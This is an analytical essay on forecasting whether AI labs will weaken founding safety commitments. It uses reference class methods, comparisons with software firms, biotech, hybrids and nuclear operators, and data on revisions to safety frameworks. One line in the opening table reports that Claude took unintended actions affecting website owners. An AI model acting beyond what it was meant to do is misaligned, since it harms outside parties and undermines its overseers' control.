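| DeepMind publishes a safety report late, 2025 | No | An established company took a similar shortcut |
| xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report, 2025 | No | The lab had no strong founding norm to lose |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to stop, February 2026 | Either | The founders were still in charge and blamed competition |
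| OpenAI pauses training and slows Astra, summer 2026 | Either | A serious incident would make most companies react |
| Employees sign the pacing letter, July 2026 | Either | Their leaders signed too |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1, September 2026 | No | Researchers' concerns outweighed a launch |
| Anthropic discloses Claude's unintended actions, October 2026 | Either | Owners of the affected websites could have exposed them anyway |
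| Anthropic delays a training run, November 2026 | No | The fastest-growing lab gave up time without an incident |

Most of the evidence against the pattern concerns decisions by senior leaders, but the dilution theory is about the rest of the staff. The table is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that growth makes a lab's leaders careless than against the idea that newcomers hold weaker norms.

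Anthropic's delay in training its next generation of models will soon provide more evidence. Amodei said the company had raised the alignment and security standard it must meet before training, and expected to start in January. If Anthropic waits longer because it hasn't met the standard, the standard will have constrained it. If it starts on time, outsiders will need the evaluators' account to tell whether it met the standard or lowered it.

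## Which organizations should AI labs be compared with when forecasting?

The labs' record covers only a few years and a handful of companies, so anyone forecasting what a lab will do next also needs evidence from other organizations. A forecaster who compares a lab with software startups will probably expect its early promises to weaken, while one who compares it with nuclear power plants may expect most of them to last.

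### How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting means estimating the chance of an outcome from how often it happened in similar past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the idea in 1979. They had found that people planning something focus on its details and neglect how similar plans turned out. Kahneman later called this the "inside view", and called starting from the results of similar plans the "outside view". Kahneman and Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, and that the inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic.

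*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's best-known example. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. In *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman has since called the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast "surely a fluke". He claims only that a well-chosen reference class puts a forecaster in roughly the right area.

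Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, finds the spread of their outcomes, and decides where the new project falls within it. For example, rail projects have cost an average of 44.7% more than their planners forecast. A planner who expects a new line to cost £1 billion should therefore start from about £1.45 billion and adjust only for good reasons. Britain's transport department adopted the method for large projects in 2004.

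The method is especially useful for AI labs because it doesn't rely on what their leaders say about themselves. Flyvbjerg blames bad forecasts partly on honest optimism and partly on planners who mislead people to get a project approved. A lab's founders could similarly predict that their culture will last both because they believe in it and because recruits and customers like to hear it. The record of other companies is at least free of these founders' biases.

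### Every lab belongs to many classes

Anthropic is a venture-backed startup, a public benefit corporation, a research laboratory and a maker of dangerous technology. Each class has its own base rate of culture change, and a forecaster can't choose among the classes from the rates alone. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have discussed versions of it since the nineteenth century.

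Many philosophers thought that the reference class problem troubled only people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects every other account of probability that gives useful guidance. In his view, a probability is always relative to some condition. A lab could therefore have an 80% chance of breaking a promise when classed as a software firm and a 30% chance when classed as a hazardous operator, without contradiction. But he conceded that this doesn't tell anyone which number to act on.

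*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. A forecaster with five or six AI labs is much closer to the single case than a car insurer with a million customers is.

Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, shows how quickly it becomes difficult to choose a reference class, the group of cases used for comparison. To estimate how long North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, will live, a forecaster could look at North Korean men of his age or at his own family, in which his brother died at 46 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seem more relevant, and dictators of small nuclear powers seem more relevant still. But if the class includes only those who know that Libya's leader was killed after giving up his nuclear program,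 Kim is its only member. Manheim concludes that any choice of class depends on a theory of what causes the outcome, so a forecaster should consult several.

### Choosing a class to suit a conclusion

This freedom lets people pick whichever reference class supports what they already think. On online forums about AI risk, some call the resulting exchanges "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's class with one of its own.

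Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, thought the term "outside view" had made the problem worse. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists eight things that people called by that name. Some were reasonable methods, such as extending a trend or deferring to experts, but another was the feeling that an idea sounded too strange to be true. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Reference class forecasting had earned its good reputation in tests, and he objected that people were using the term to give the same credibility to methods with no such record. He wanted them to drop the term and name the method they were using.

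A critical review on the same page called Kokotajlo's advice to stop using the term "outside view" too absolute, since people misuse many words that are still worth keeping. Another reader defended the distinction because some arguments rely on patterns and others on mechanisms, and it helps to know which kind one is hearing. Kokotajlo found the milder advice sensible but stood by his own. An obvious weakness of his advice is that people can stop using the term and still pick a reference class to suit their conclusion.

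One participant in the debate proposed testing whether the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. If it does, the forecaster is drawing an analogy, whatever they call it. Kokotajlo accepted the distinction and described analogy as similar to using a reference class but with lower standards, since the cases can be fewer and less alike. By this test, nearly every comparison between an AI lab and an older organization is an analogy.

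Analogies can still be useful if there are enough of them. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investment decisions and found that a whole class of analogies worked better than a few that the decision maker already knew. In a second test, similarity ratings forecast film revenue better than regression models did. Lovallo explains in a McKinsey interview, *How to take the 'outside view'*, that people rated how similar a film was to 40 others, knowing little more about it than its poster and a line or two of description.

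The same idea can be applied to labs. If *s* is how similar a past organization is to the lab, and *y* is 1 if that organization weakened its promise and 0 if it didn't, a simple forecast is

(*s*₁*y*₁ + *s*₂*y*₂ + …)/(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …).

Forecasters can make cheating harder, even when it's unintentional, by listing the organizations first and having other people rate them without knowing the outcomes. For instance, a rater might read a description of Etsy in 2015 that omits the company's name and everything that happened afterwards.

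### Five candidate classes

Suppose the question is whether a lab will weaken a founding safety commitment within three years of making it. A founding safety commitment here means a safety promise that the lab published in its early years or in the first version of its safety framework. The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 would count, since GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces it to the first version of the company's policy, published 29 months earlier.

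A good comparison class needs to resemble the labs, contain many cases and have reliable records of what happened. The most important similarities are those that affect the outcome, such as who can change a company's promises and who loses money if the company keeps them.

| Class | Likeness to an AI lab | Number of past cases | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed software firms | Close on growth, investors and staff, but their products are less dangerous | Thousands | Archived web pages preserve many promises, though few about safety |
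| Biotech and other deep-technology ventures | Close on scientists and capital, but regulators often decide when a product is safe | Thousands in biotech, fewer elsewhere | Good on test results, weaker on founding promises |
| Mission-driven hybrids | Close on the conflict between purpose and profit, but most grow slowly | Hundreds or more | Good within some industries, hard to combine across them |
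| Wartime and corporate research laboratories | Close on talent, secrecy and rivalry, but many had a single guaranteed funder | A few dozen well-known ones | Detailed histories with no common measure |
| Operators of hazardous technology | Close on danger to outsiders, but they grow slowly under strict licenses | Hundreds of plants, fewer companies | Decades of incident and inspection records |

**Software firms** recruit from the same companies as the labs and often raise money from the same investors. They also abandon early principles without seeking outside approval. In 1998 Google's founders wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be biased toward advertisers, and two years later Google began selling search ads. Few software firms have promised to hold back a dangerous product, so a base rate would have to use other promises, such as those about privacy. *Silent Revision*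 (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers revise their safety frameworks, cites earlier research that used the Internet Archive to follow more than a million privacy policies over time. A researcher could use that collection to count how many startups weakened their first privacy promise within three years.

**Biotechnology firms** also employ many scientists and spend heavily for years before they have a product, and their partners took more control when money was scarce. Unlike the labs, they need a regulator to decide that a drug is safe enough before they can sell it. The best data on their outcomes cover whether they publish results as promised. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and two colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that sponsors had published results within the legal deadline for only 41% of 4,209 clinical trials covered by a US reporting law, and for 64% by the time of the study. Universities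 ran many of the trials, and companies did better than most other sponsors. Still, these figures are a reason to doubt that AI labs will publish safety results on time just because a law now requires it.

**Mission-driven hybrids** resemble the labs in the most relevant way, because they made a public promise that could reduce their profits. Microfinance lenders show that such organizations don't always drift. Hospitals provide a much larger sample of organizations that changed their legal form. In 2014 Karen Joynt and two colleagues studied 237 US hospitals that had converted to for-profit ownership. The hospitals' finances improved without a rise in death rates relative to similar hospitals or a drop in the share of poor patients they treated. However, hospitals have to meet outside standards of care, and the study didn't measure what staff believed. Hybrids also have different missions,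 so a forecaster has to decide whether a larger average loan and a shorter safety test are the same kind of failure.

**Research laboratories** provide vivid stories but hardly any statistics. Many scientists joined Los Alamos because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Only Joseph Rotblat is known to have left for reasons of conscience when that fear faded, and the others kept working after Germany surrendered. The laboratory stopped letting scientists assemble nearly critical masses of plutonium by hand only after a second fatal accident, in 1946, with the same piece of plutonium as the first. Both stories seem relevant to AI labs, but they concern one laboratory during a world war. Forecasters can use such cases to identify what might happen, but not to estimate how likely it is.

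**Nuclear plants** are the best-documented comparison. After US states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that earned more when the plants ran more. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared these reactors with the others and found that they generated more power and that safety improved. So stronger commercial incentives don't always weaken safety. But a nuclear plant loses revenue as soon as it shuts down unexpectedly, so its owner has a financial reason to prevent faults. AI labs may have a weaker incentive, since a model can earn money for months before anyone discovers a fault.

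Even a strict regulator can give in to a company it oversees. In late 2001, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio persuaded US regulators to let it postpone a safety inspection by several weeks. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten a large hole in its lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

For this question, the most important difference between the classes is who can change a safety promise. A nuclear operator needs its regulator's approval to relax its main safety duties, because they are conditions of its license, whereas an AI lab can rewrite most of its own framework. As Zhu explains, California requires large developers to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the European Union's code of practice calls for a changelog. Neither requirement stops a lab from weakening a promise,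 so on this point labs are more like software firms than nuclear operators.

### A worked forecast

This example uses three of the classes and invented numbers. Suppose that 80% of software firms weakened a comparable founding commitment within three years, as did 50% of hybrids and 30% of hazardous operators. One forecaster thinks growth and investors matter most, and so gives software firms half the total weight. Another thinks danger to the public matters most, and gives half to hazardous operators.

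| Class | Invented base rate | Weight if growth matters most | Weight if danger matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firms | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hybrids | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hazardous operators | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Forecast** | | **0.61** | **0.46** |

The first forecast is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.61, and the second is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.46. The forecasters agree about every past case but disagree about whether a lab is more likely than not to weaken its promise, so they need to justify their weights. Because labs can rewrite their own promises, 0.61 seems the better starting point, though a law requiring a regulator to approve changes would justify moving toward 0.46.

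The next step is to add what the labs themselves have done. The forecaster first decides how many observed cases the starting estimate is worth. If it is worth *n* cases, and *k* out of *m* labs have weakened a founding commitment, the new estimate is

(*n* × starting estimate + *k*)/(*n* + *m*).

If the forecaster gives 0.61 the weight of ten cases, and three of four labs made such a change, the estimate becomes (6.1 + 3)/(10 + 4) = 0.65.

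That calculation treats the four labs as independent, but they compete with one another, hire one another's staff and copy one another's policies. When one relaxes a promise, the others have more reason to do the same. Statisticians handle this by counting related cases as fewer than they appear. If the correlation between any two labs' outcomes is ρ, then *m* labs are worth about

*m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

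independent ones. With a correlation of one third, four labs count as two. Three changes in four then become 1.5 in two, and the estimate is (6.1 + 1.5)/(10 + 2) = 0.63.

The correction is small here because the labs' record was already close to the starting estimate. The weights matter more than the correction. A forecaster who started from 0.46 would reach only 0.54 after adding the same four labs as independent cases, so the gap between the two forecasters narrows from 15 percentage points to 11. Reducing it to five points would take 20 independent labs, far more than exist. Forecasts like this will therefore depend heavily on which older organizations people choose for the foreseeable future.

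### What a real base rate looks like

Zhu's study provides data on one comparison class, AI developers themselves. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, and seven of them have revised theirs under a new version label. Zhu followed individual commitments through 12 revisions and recorded whether each stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Zhu counted a change if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would happen as a result.

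All seven developers weakened, removed or moved at least one commitment. This base rate of 100% is of little use for forecasting, because companies that rewrite dozens of commitments will nearly always weaken at least one. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% were weakened, removed or moved.

Zhu's data allow a rough estimate of the chance that a particular commitment will weaken, which neither figure gives. The 12 earlier versions contained 536 commitments in total, counting a commitment again each time it appeared in a new version. The developers weakened, removed or moved 230 of them (43%). The rate ranged from about 2% in one of xAI's revisions to 81% when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0.

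If a lab makes two typical revisions in three years, and each has a 43% chance of weakening a given promise, the chance that the promise is weakened at least once is 1 − 0.57², or about two thirds. This is close to the 0.65 in the worked forecast only by coincidence, so it doesn't support the invented numbers.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Leaders may hesitate to change a founding promise because it gets more attention than a line about how often a committee meets, but it may also be the hardest promise to keep. The calculation assumes that a promise which survived one revision is as likely as any other to be weakened in the next, although it may have survived because the company values it. The 12 revisions also leave out five of Anthropic's smaller ones, which would probably have lowered the average.

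Deciding what counts as weakening requires judgement too. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Zhu counted the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment as a weakening, which it plainly was, but some other changes are harder to classify. Claude models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only person who coded the documents independently of them. The models largely agreed on the direction of changes, which shows that the coding rules were consistent but not that they were right.

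*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company may improve its internal practice while simplifying its public promises, or do the reverse. Some changes may also correct badly designed promises. A weaker document therefore does not necessarily mean a weaker culture, and a forecast about culture needs to support the 43% figure with evidence about conduct, such as how long labs delayed releases.

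Zhu also found that companies' own accounts of a revision did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, and its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anyone who built a base rate from press releases, for any class in the table, would therefore miss many weakened commitments.

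Comparisons between industries can therefore mislead. If one researcher reads every line of the labs' frameworks and another relies on news reports about software firms, the labs will look worse even if both groups behave the same way. Zhu acknowledges having no comparison class, so the study can't show whether AI developers weaken their promises more than other companies do. Researchers could find out by applying the same rules to first and later versions of software firms' privacy policies, or to the published safety commitments of chemical companies.

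### Do the labs have any precedent?

Someone might reasonably object that averages from other organizations could be worthless for forecasting AI labs, because no earlier organization combined such fast growth, such large debts to suppliers, founders who fear their own product, and software that does much of the staff's work.

People say that most large projects are too unusual to compare with others, and this objection is usually weaker than it sounds. Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls the habit "uniqueness bias" and cites research in which managers who saw their IT projects as unique performed significantly worse than others. California had never built a high-speed railway, but dozens of similar lines existed elsewhere. NASA's leaders rejected the claim that even the Apollo program was too special to compare with anything, because the knowledge,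 technology and resources for a Moon landing already existed. Their engineers first estimated the cost at $10 billion, assuming everything would work. The leaders had them raise the estimate to $13 billion, then asked Congress for $20 billion, and Apollo stayed within that budget.

Rejecting every comparison also tends to protect optimistic forecasts, because the forecaster still has to predict something and will usually rely on the lab's own plans and its founders' characters. Kahneman's team took this inside view when it expected to finish its curriculum in 30 months at most.

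But the objection has some merit. Flyvbjerg conceded in 2006 that the outside view can miss outcomes outside the historical record, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new technologies. Costs are also easier to compare across projects than cultures are across companies. The objection is strongest against a single forecast of whether a lab's culture will change, because that forecast requires past organizations that resemble the lab in every important way.

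Forecasting each startup pattern separately requires much less similarity between AI labs and the organizations they are compared with. How quickly newcomers come to outnumber veterans depends on hiring and departures, so a retailer that tripled its staff in a year can be a good precedent even though it never trained an AI model. Selective exit depends on why people joined and what they would lose by leaving, so the same retailer is probably a poor precedent for it. The table lists a suggested reference class for each pattern and an outcome that researchers could count.

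| Pattern | Comparison class | Outcome to count |
|---|---|---|
| Formalization | Technology firms that grew past 1,000 employees | How often a written procedure replaced one manager's judgement in launch decisions |
| Dilution by newcomers | Firms in any industry that at least doubled their staff two years running | Whether newcomers and veterans gave different answers about the same conflict |
| Separate subcultures | Companies that merged research groups or opened several large offices | Whether teams followed the same rule differently |
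| More weight for commercial aims | Hybrids and biotech firms with large fixed payments | Whether they dropped a costly practice when revenue fell short |
| Selective exit | Mission-driven companies in the two years after a stock market listing | Whether people who joined for the mission left faster than others |
| Founder imprint | Companies whose founders kept voting control for at least ten years | Whether an early practice lasted after it became expensive |

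Splitting the question up can give the wrong odds of several patterns occurring together, because the patterns influence one another. In another invented example, a lab's founders have an 80% chance of staying. If they stay, newcomers have a 20% chance of weakening a norm, and safety veterans have an independent 20% chance of leaving in large numbers. If the founders go, both chances rise to 90%. The overall probability of each outcome is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. Multiplying 0.34 by itself suggests a 12% chance that both will happen. The correct figure is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.9², or about 19%, because the founders' departure would make both more likely.

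A forecaster should therefore look for shared causes before combining separate forecasts. A change of leadership is one, and a sudden shortage of money is another, since it could push a lab toward commercial aims and drive out its safety staff at the same time.

For some features of the labs, even a narrow class of comparable organizations is hard to find. Companies have handed work to machines before, but those machines didn't write code, review it and answer newcomers' questions. A forecaster estimating how AI agents will affect a norm of caution has to reason mainly from causes, give a wide range, and narrow it as the labs publish more about their own staff.
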